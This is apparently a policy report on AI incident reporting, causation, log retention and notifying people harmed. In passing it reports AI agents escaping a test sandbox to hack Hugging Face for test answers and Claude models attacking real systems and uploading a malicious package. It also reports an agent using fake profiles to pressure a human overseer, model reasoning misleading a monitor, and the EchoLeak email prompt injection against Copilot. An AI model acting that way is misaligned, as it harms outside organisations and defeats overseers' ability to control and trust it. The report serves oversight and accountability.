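Three US government bodies responded to the year's incidents with voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian networks. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, for instance by running programs or sending messages. The guidance has ten practices in five stages:

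- **Prepare:** build technical controls (1) and get staff ready to respond (2).
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity (3), and test and secure the monitors (4).
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence (5), and shut down the unwanted activity (6).
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent (7).
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10).

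The preparation stage includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company, because they may well be the first to notice one.

An SI control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the controls that keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator, or an attacker who has hijacked the agent, told it to do. Nobody outside the company has to be affected. A large unauthorised payment by an agent could be a control incident even if the bank reversed it the same day. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

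These definitions cover far more of what agents do than the state laws do, since they require neither injury nor deception. They leave out ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answer to a question it was supposed to answer. NIST took a wider view in IR 8621, its November 2026 report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. That report also covers harm from misuse and malfunction, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST says the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need clarifying.

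### The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's test incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that it had detected a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The company had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to have no internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

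California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The category also excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke, but this test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so that requirement was arguably met. The hardest requirement to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because one break-in with limited damage is far less serious than mass injury.

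They object to making deception a condition for requesting an incident's details, because an official often needs those details to judge whether a model deceived its developer.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real outside systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. If Anthropic is right, California's deception category probably does not cover these incidents either.

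The Hugging Face breach was clearly a control incident under the federal definition. Anthropic's cases are less certain, because the models were carrying out a security test their operator had assigned. They probably still count, since real companies were outside the test's intended scope.

Euronext reported around the end of July that, according to a Commission official, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not cover similar incidents in future. The early reports left basic questions unanswered. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that in November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected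 the EU and what the companies had changed since.

The public learned of the year's incidents from AI companies, a company that AI agents had breached, independent researchers and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The public learned of none of them through a mandatory reporting system, although California and the EU already had such systems.

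### How much to report, and who should see it

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use by companies. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy group at Georgetown University, also count near misses as incidents in their proposed reporting template. The argument is that a near miss can reveal a fault before it injures someone. American medical device makers already have to report some near misses.

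The main objection to reporting near misses is the volume of reports. In the dosing example, 380 of the 400 dangerous answers each month are near misses. If the deployer had to file a separate report on each dangerous answer, it would write 20 times as many reports as it would for injuries alone, and a regulator would have to read them. A monthly total would take much less work to write and read. It would also be more informative, because the jump from 40 dangerous answers to 400 would be obvious.

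Arnold and Llerena would similarly let companies report many events periodically and in aggregate, and send only a short notice while they are still dealing with an emergency. The narrow categories in today's laws would apply only to more burdensome disclosures. However, the FDA's trouble with summary reports on medical devices suggests caution about aggregate reporting.

To count dangerous answers, the deployer must also be able to recognise them, which it could do by having pharmacists check a random sample. After the update, a sample of 3,000 answers would contain three dangerous ones on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 95%. At the old error rate, the chance of finding at least one would be about 26%, so a single dangerous answer would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, but three would be a good reason to investigate. No rule in the table would require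 the deployer to check a sample today.

The other main dispute is over confidentiality. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets, and a detailed account of a security weakness can help attackers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, which they could do only because OpenAI had published a summary. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of internal AI use, since a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on it. The FDA has published adverse-event reports for years, so mandatory reporting and public access can coexist. A sensible compromise might be to publish what happened and how many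 people it affected, but withhold the technical details until the weakness is fixed.

GovAI also proposes trials of safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information currently attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent. A safe harbour could deprive affected people of compensation if it blocks lawsuits, but not if it only waives regulators' fines.

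### Who would report the dosing errors

Under the AI rules described here, at most one company in the dosing example would have to report anything, and it might never learn of the injuries.

| Rule | Would anyone have to report? |
|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No, at least until the high-risk rules start, and probably not then |
| EU, Article 55 | Perhaps the developer, if its model has systemic risk and it learns of a serious injury in the EU |
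| California, New York and Illinois | No |
| US federal practices | No. They are voluntary, and a wrong answer is not a control incident |

Article 73 would probably not require reports of the injuries even after the high-risk rules begin. If the assistant is a medical device, the article requires AI reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, and physical injuries fall under medical device law. If it is not a medical device, it is probably not high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems for emergency triage but not for general advice about medicines.

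The state laws place no duty on the deployer, because it has not trained a frontier model. The developer may have trained one, but this case fits none of the four categories. The catastrophic threshold applies only to harm from a single incident, and only to a few kinds of conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The case does not meet it, even though the assistant injures its fiftieth person, near the threshold's number, about two and a half months after the update. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many. Treating the faulty update as one incident would capture the scale of the harm much better than treating each overdose separately.

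That leaves Article 55, which would require the developer to report a serious injury. But the deployer deals with the patients and receives their complaints, and the article does not oblige it to pass anything on to the developer. The developer of an open-weight model may know even less, because it receives no logs from the copies other people run and may never have heard of the health assistant.

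An injured user has few ways to report the harm. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), but an overdose does not qualify. The user could submit the case to AIID, but its editors cannot compel the deployer to answer questions or hand over logs. Both routes also depend on the user recognising that the chatbot's answer was wrong. People affected by a diffuse harm may have no reason to suspect it, for example when a hiring program marks thousands of applicants slightly too low.

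Older medical law is more likely to lead to a report than any of the AI laws. If the FDA treated the assistant as a medical device, the deployer would normally have 30 days to report a serious injury after learning that the assistant might have caused it.

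## Tracing a harm to a model, a version and a responsible party

When a car, a hip implant or a batch of tablets hurts someone, investigators can usually identify which one was responsible. Every car sold in the United States since the 1981 model year has a 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), which encodes the manufacturer, model year, factory and serial number. Most medical devices carry a unique device identifier (UDI), which gives the maker and model and often the lot or serial number. Items from the same production run share a lot number, so if one tablet is faulty, investigators know which others to check. Most new cars also have a crash recorder that saves speed, braking and other measurements from the seconds before an impact.

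AI systems have only partial counterparts.

| Physical product | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| VIN: one particular car | An identifier for one running agent or session | Proposed, with no common standard |
| UDI: maker and model | The exact version of a model | Usually inside the company, less reliably outside it |
| Lot number: items made together | A record of everything running at one time, including the model, instructions and filters | Some companies keep one, and few outsiders can see it |
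| Crash recorder: the last seconds | A log of the conversation and the system's actions | Common, but the contents and storage time vary |

US rules require software that the FDA regulates as a medical device to display its unique device identifier (UDI) at start-up or in a menu. If the maker sells the software without physical packaging, the UDI must include the version. Chatbots that are not medical devices have no such duty. Developers of hosted models do often offer dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, alongside a general name that always leads to the newest version. A deployer that uses the general name may have no record of when the model changed.

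### The records an investigator needs

The model is only one part of a chatbot. The deployer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and may connect the model to databases, calculators and safety filters. Any of these could have produced a dangerous dose.

| Record | What it could reveal in the dosing example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the answer came from before or after the update |
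| System prompt | Whether the deployer had asked for short answers without warnings |
| Settings | How much chance entered into the choice of words |
| Conversation | Whether the user gave a weight in pounds or kilograms |
| Retrieved data | Whether the assistant drew on an outdated dosing leaflet |
| Tool calls | Whether a dose calculator returned an error |
| Safety-filter decisions | Whether a filter checked the answer and passed it |

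*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation to connect such records to causes, which it sorts into three groups. System factors are choices made in building the product, such as the training data, system prompt and surrounding code. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. The term does not imply that the system has a human-like mind.

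One overdose can involve contextual, cognitive and system factors. Suppose a parent writes that a child weighs 33, meaning pounds, and the assistant calculates a dose for 33 kilograms, which is 2.2 times the correct amount. The missing unit is a contextual factor, and reading the number as kilograms is a cognitive error. If an update had trained the model to ask fewer follow-up questions, that would be a system factor. The deployer could fix the problem by requiring a unit, and the developer could by retraining the model. An investigator who saw only the wrong answer would not know about either fix.

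Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Public accounts omit the logs needed to tell which happened, so outsiders can't judge how well Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

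Change logs help establish whose decision was at fault. In the dosing example, the developer might have supplied a new model the same day the deployer installed a new system prompt. An engineer could separate the effects of the two changes by running the same 10,000 questions through all four combinations of old and new model and prompt. The table shows how many dangerous answers to expect under each of three explanations.

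| Combination | Fault in the model | Fault in the prompt | Fault only in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New model, old prompt | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Old model, new prompt | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| New model, new prompt | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The outcome in the last column is a realistic possibility. When OpenAI investigated GPT-4o's excessive flattery in 2025, it suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The test also requires the old model, which the developer may have retired, and cooperation between two companies that each have a reason to hope the other is at fault.

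### Replaying an answer

The same model may give different answers to the same question. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Engineers can turn this randomness off by setting a value called temperature to zero, but the answers can still differ. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the word chosen when two have nearly equal probabilities.

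Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). After they rewrote the software to keep the order of calculation fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. Even with this change, rerunning a prompt would not reproduce an answer that depended on a web page that has since changed.

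Replays are still useful if investigators use them to measure how often an error occurs. Suppose the question that led to one overdose produces the dangerous answer 5% of the time. A single replay would probably look safe, and investigators would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error. If a company tried the question twice and got safe answers, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't make the error.

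Anthropic did something similar with the test incidents of 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. One model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when researchers edited the transcript to include clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Investigators can rarely repeat a crash with one detail changed, but they can do this with an AI system if somebody has kept the transcript and the model.

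### How long to keep conversations

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period and keep them longer when an incident needs investigation. Their 2025 paper reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

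Keeping logs for 30 days would not be long enough in the dosing example. The three reports a regulator needs for a signal would take two and a half months to arrive, and by then the logs would cover only 20 of the 50 people injured. Keeping logs for six months would preserve all 50 conversations. But if 98% of injuries went unreported, the three reports would take so long to arrive that even six months of logs would miss the first 30 of 150 injuries.

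Aviation has lost evidence the same way. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. Workers had removed the panel at the factory the previous September, but Boeing could not find a record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage after 30 days. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Congress later required 25-hour recorders.

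The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years. These duties have not started yet, and they would probably apply to the health assistant only if it counted as a medical device. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which need not mean the full text of every conversation.

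Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, with extra protection for health information. People can ask a company to delete their data, although it may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if someone needs it for a legal claim. Before anyone complains, though, the company may not know that a claim exists, so deleting the data is the safer choice.

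The case for deletion is strong. To preserve evidence for the 120 people injured over six months, the deployer would have to store 2.4 million questions about medicines, or 20,000 for each injured person. Some would reveal pregnancies, addictions or suicidal thoughts, and a breach could expose them all. People who know a chatbot keeps their questions may also avoid asking ones they need answered.

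A short storage period lets the company that may be liable decide how long the evidence survives. Letting users decide is also a problem, because a parent may delete a conversation that led to a child's overdose. In a 2025 copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the general duty to keep conversations ended after about four months.

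Several compromises would reduce the conflict:

- **Keep risky conversations longer.** Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe. The deployer could keep answers about doses for a year and delete the rest after a month.
- **Store names separately.** Investigators could study the conversations without seeing who wrote them. Sidhu and colleagues caution that attackers may still be able to identify people in such data.
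- **Keep a fingerprint instead of the text.** A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing one word changes the code. After deleting a conversation, the deployer could use the hash to check a copy that the user had saved.
- **Freeze the data on request.** The GDPR lets people ask a company to hold data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim.

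The first option seems most useful for the dosing example because it works even if injured people don't realise they need a record. A hash helps only people who saved the conversation, and they would have to act before the deletion date for a freeze to help.

A log is also only as trustworthy as the company that keeps it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a system called FlashProve. The provider commits to a particular model and then produces a mathematical proof that a given response came from it. That would expose a secret substitution, but it can't establish that the response was safe. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype adds 70 to 95 times overhead. Routine use on 400,000 answers a month therefore seems unlikely for now.

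### Identifying agents, content and copied models

Logs are of little use to a third party who does not know whose system caused the harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information such as the system's developer and any past incidents. A shop that received a fraudulent order from an agent could report the identifier, and the agent's provider could then find the matching log.

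Identifiers fail if an agent omits them or pretends to be human. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its automated visits as traffic from an ordinary Chrome browser when websites blocked them, which Perplexity disputed. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), British government testers reported a year later that an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had created fake online profiles and used them to pressure a person overseeing a software project. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but that would give dishonest operators another reason to disguise their agents as people. GovAI recommends making agent attribution more reliable.

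A watermark is meant to identify the source from the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports a test on nearly 20 million chatbot responses, which found no loss of quality in users' ratings. However, the method works only where the model has a choice of words. "Take 500 mg" offers almost none, and rewriting a longer text weakens the pattern. Forgery is a more serious problem for tracing blame. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could learn enough about a watermark for less than $50 to imitate or remove it, with an average success rate above 80%.

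Signed provenance data record a file's origin and edits, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The main standard for images and video is C2PA. Many platforms strip C2PA records when someone uploads a file. When The Washington Post posted a labelled AI-generated video on eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and only in the description. A file with a valid signature can also contain false provenance information. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its camera models after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

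Open-weight models also need a lineage record, which lists the models each one was built from, because somebody may download a model, retrain it, merge it with another and publish the result under a new name. Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the parent model, but its accuracy depends on their honesty and care. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the platform and found that derived models often had looser licences than their parents' terms allowed. Safety warnings could also be lost as models are modified and republished.

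Sometimes a model's quirks reveal which model it was built from. In 2024 a Chinese team noticed that a model released by a student team in California could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, an ability that came from the Chinese team's unpublished training data. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model. Developers can also plant a fingerprint, such as an odd reply to a secret question. But Nasery and colleagues defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). These methods probably work better against careless copiers than against those determined to hide the copying.

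### The probability of causation

Knowing which system gave an answer does not establish that the answer caused an injury. General causation concerns whether a product can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation concerns whether it caused this person's harm. General causation is easy to show in the dosing example, since taking too much medicine can injure people. Specific causation is harder to show because, even before the update, the assistant was injuring two people a month.

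Let R₀ be the injury rate without the update and R₁ the rate with it. The relative risk, RR, is R₁/R₀. After the update, R₀ of the injuries would have happened anyway, and the excess is R₁ − R₀. The share of injuries attributable to the update is therefore:

(R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR

In the dosing example, injuries rise from 2 to 20 a month among the same number of users, so RR = 10 and the share caused by the update is 9/10, or 18 of the 20 injuries. If nothing else distinguishes the victims, each has a 90% probability of having been injured because of the update, but nobody can say which two would have been injured anyway. That probability would be 50% at a relative risk of 2 and 33% at 1.5.

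The result holds only if the users before and after 1 March were similar. If a hospital began sending its sickest patients to the assistant that month, some of the increase would be due to them. The result also requires that the old rate would have continued without the update.

The counts must also be large enough to trust. With only one month of injuries on each side, 2 before and 20 after, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk is about 2.4 to 88, so the probability of causation could be anywhere from 59% to 99%. Counting dangerous answers gives a much more precise estimate. With 40 before and 400 after, the relative risk is between about 7 and 14, and the probability of causation is between 86% and 93%, if a dangerous answer is as likely to injure someone as before.

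The formula also assumes that the update protected nobody. Suppose the update corrected errors that used to injure two people a month and introduced different errors that injure 20. The update would then have caused all 20 injuries, but the formula would still give 90%. If the other assumptions hold, 90% is a minimum.

Logs can give a better estimate for an individual case than the average does. If investigators have the victim's question, they can replay it many times on both versions, which nobody can do with a patient and a drug. It is strong evidence that the update caused the harm if the old version never recommends the overdose, and evidence against it if the old version does so just as often as the new one. Ruling out the update does not clear the deployer, because the two injuries a month that the update did not cause still followed a dangerous answer from the assistant.

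### Independent investigation

The people who can run these tests usually work for the companies that might be responsible. Aviation deals with this by giving the investigation to a separate body. Under the international rules, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can inspect wreckage, take the flight recorders and compel people to produce documents or testify. For expert help, it lets the airline, the manufacturer and others take part in its investigations, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. US law keeps the NTSB's reports, including its conclusion about probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. The NTSB publishes transcripts of relevant cockpit conversations but not the recordings. Because it cannot punish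 anyone or write the rules, it makes safety recommendations to the regulator and the industry.

Relying on the manufacturer's engineers creates a conflict of interest, which the Board tries to manage by controlling what participants may disclose. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after the company discussed unreleased details with reporters.

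*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI, like aviation and nuclear power, as a "security-critical" sector and recommends an incident regime required by law. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Courts can order disclosure, but only after somebody has sued.

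Outside review of AI companies currently depends on their consent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic could veto publication of one October 2026 review or redact any passage in it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

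The terms then improved. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported wider access that same month. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, for a November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Still, METR needed Anthropic's permission to begin, while an air-accident investigator does not need the airline's.

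### Casar's request for Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is an example of a company investigating itself. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It judged them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. It said it could not yet release most transcripts because it had to protect the organisations its models had attacked. It promised to publish one transcript with light redactions within a week and said it was discussing a review with METR.

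On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish the logs and answer 17 questions. Anthropic's own research had found that models often leave out the real influences on their behaviour when they write out their reasoning, so one of their questions was what other evidence supported the company's explanation.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because it neither released the logs nor fully answered most of the questions. One unanswered question was how often Anthropic's models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. Casar argued that without the logs, outsiders could not test the company's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He asked for full answers by 15 September. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic,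 Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) records a similar complaint to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

A week later Anthropic released the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, along with a much longer analysis. It withdrew part of its July explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until the evidence became unambiguous. The model's reasoning had also misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic tested on the transcript. A model's written reasoning is closer to a driver's account of a crash than to a crash recorder's independent measurement of the car's speed.

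The first search also missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's concern for the organisations it harmed is a good reason not to publish everything, since transcripts may contain passwords or describe weaknesses that still need fixing. It is a weaker reason to leave general questions unanswered, and an official investigator could still read the files in private. METR's agreement gives it broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. The four incidents involved seven runs, and the September release made one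 run's transcript public.

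## Telling the people affected: lessons from data-breach notification

In April 2002 someone broke into a California state computer that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees. The state took about a month to notice and roughly two more weeks to warn the employees. Legislators responded that year with the first data-breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003. The law requires an organisation to tell Californians when it has reason to believe that an unauthorised person has acquired certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. By 2018 every US state had a similar law.

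Europe's GDPR has separate duties to tell regulators (Article 33) and the people affected (Article 34).

| | California: individuals | GDPR: regulator | GDPR: individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider acquires listed kinds of data | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A high risk to people is likely |
| Deadline | 30 days after discovery | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | "Without undue delay" |
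| Contents | What happened, which data, what the company is doing, what the person can do | Kind and size of breach, likely consequences, countermeasures | Kind of breach, likely consequences and countermeasures, in plain language |
| Main exemption | Encrypted data, if the key is safe | Low risk | Encrypted data, or later action that removes the high risk |

California's 30-day limit took effect only in January 2026. Before that, companies had to notify people without "unreasonable delay". If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice.

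Two details matter for AI. A contractor that discovers a breach in data it handles for another company must tell that company, which usually knows the people involved. Both laws also allow a public announcement when individual notices are impractical. California permits this if notices would cost more than $250,000, more than 500,000 people need one, or the company lacks contact details.

### Whether notices reduce harm

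People who are told that their data was breached can act before a thief does, for example by freezing their credit file so that nobody can take out a loan in their name. Companies may also protect data better if they know they would have to notify people of a breach.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated the combined effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, found a reduction of just under 2%.

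The true effect could be larger, because a notice may prompt complaints from victims who would otherwise have stayed silent. National companies may also have notified customers in states that did not yet require it, which would make states with and without the requirement look more alike. But *More than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), which covers 2005 to 2017, also found only a slight reduction.

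People seem more likely to act if they know a breach involves them. *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (Mikhed and Vogan, 2018) studied a 2012 breach at South Carolina's tax agency. Some victims of the data theft checked or froze their credit files, but people who had only been exposed to news of the breach hardly reacted.

### Ignored letters and late ones

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, counted about 1.7 billion breach notices in the United States in 2024, roughly five per resident. Many apparently go unread. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches.

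The letters are partly to blame. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices and found them long and hard to read. Many played down the chance that the reader was affected, and many buried their advice in long paragraphs.

Organizations commonly offer free credit monitoring after a breach, but often few people accept it. Attackers stole records on 22.1 million people from the US government's personnel office, and about 3 million of them, or 13%, had signed up for monitoring by September 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Data Breaches* (2019). The service included identity theft insurance, which had paid 61 people an average of $1,800. In a 2016 RAND survey, by contrast, 62% of people who remembered a recent notice said they had accepted free monitoring, but people who remember a notice are probably the ones who took it seriously.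 Ignoring the offer may be reasonable, since monitoring reveals fraud only after it has happened.

Notices can be late because a company is slow to detect a breach or slow to disclose it. In late 2014, Yahoo's security team learned within days that intruders had taken data on hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company did not tell users until September 2016. Marriott announced a breach of its Starwood hotel bookings in November 2018, less than three months after the first alert, but the intruders had been in the system since 2014. A notification deadline would have helped Yahoo's users much more than Marriott's guests.

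### Existing rights to notice of AI decisions

People already have several rights to learn that an AI system is involved in a decision about them, but these rights mostly don't extend to being told if the system is later found to have been wrong.

| Law | What a person can learn |
|---|---|
| GDPR | That a company makes significant decisions about them entirely by computer, and meaningful information about the logic |
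| EU AI Act, since August 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | That a listed high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, and an explanation of its role if the decision seriously affects them |
| US credit law | That a lender has refused them, the main reasons, and which credit bureau supplied a report |

Suppose a lender discovers in June that its model wrongly rejected 500 applicants in March. The lender sent them their refusals and reasons in March, and none of these rules clearly requires it to write again. Breach-notification law does not require it either, because a model's mistake is not a breach of security.

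Where the law does require someone to report an error, the report usually goes to another organisation. A US bank that discovers it gave a credit bureau wrong information must correct it with the bureau, but need not tell the customer. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a provider that finds its system does not comply with the Act must inform the deployers, who have no general duty to tell the people affected.

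In 2022, a coding error led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks. The company said fewer than 300,000 people had scores off by 25 points or more. Equifax told lenders about the error, but many consumers first heard of it from news reports that summer.

English healthcare law is a closer model for a duty to tell people about harm from AI. Since 2014, hospitals have had to tell patients about certain serious safety incidents in their care, apologise, and follow up in writing. In product recalls, companies also notify owners of faults found after sale. But unlike a hospital, which knows who its patients are, an AI company may not know whom its system has affected.

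### Users, subjects of decisions and third parties

After a breach, the stolen database is usually itself a list of the people to notify. AI systems produce no such list automatically.

| Affected person | Example | Who could reach them |
|---|---|---|
| User | A parent who asks about a dose | The deployer, if the parent has an account |
| Subject of a decision | A job applicant whom a program scores too low | The employer, but probably not the program's developer |
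| Third party | The child who takes the dose | Often only the user |

People who are the subject of a decision, such as job or loan applicants, are often the easiest to notify because the employer or lender normally keeps their applications. Users are harder to reach if they can ask questions without signing in. Even when users have accounts, the company may know only that they read an answer, not whether they acted on it.

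Third parties are the hardest to reach. If a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, its deployer would have to search stored conversations for a name it has no reason to look for. Sometimes an intermediary can help. When AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing deceived people on GitHub, a platform for software projects, the institute worked with GitHub to notify the users involved, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). GitHub could contact them because they all had accounts.

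A notice can also cause harm. A letter about a wrong dose of HIV medicine could reveal a diagnosis to whoever opens it, so a message inside the user's account would be safer.

### Warning people in the dosing example

The deployer could warn only the 400 people who receive a dangerous answer each month if it had logs, contact details and a reliable way to recognise those answers. Without logs it would have to warn all 400,000 people who asked about a dose, and 999 of every 1,000 warnings would go to people whose answers were safe.

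In practice the deployer would probably search its logs with an imperfect program. Suppose the program flags 95% of dangerous answers and 1% of safe ones.

| Method | Warnings each month | People with a dangerous answer who get one |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect search of logs | 400 | 400 |
| Program only | 4,376 | 380 |
| No logs | 400,000 | 400 |

Only about 9% of the program's warnings would be correct. But at one minute per answer, a pharmacist could check all 4,376 in 73 hours and remove the false alarms. The 20 people who received dangerous answers that the program missed would still not be told, unless the deployer also posted a general warning.

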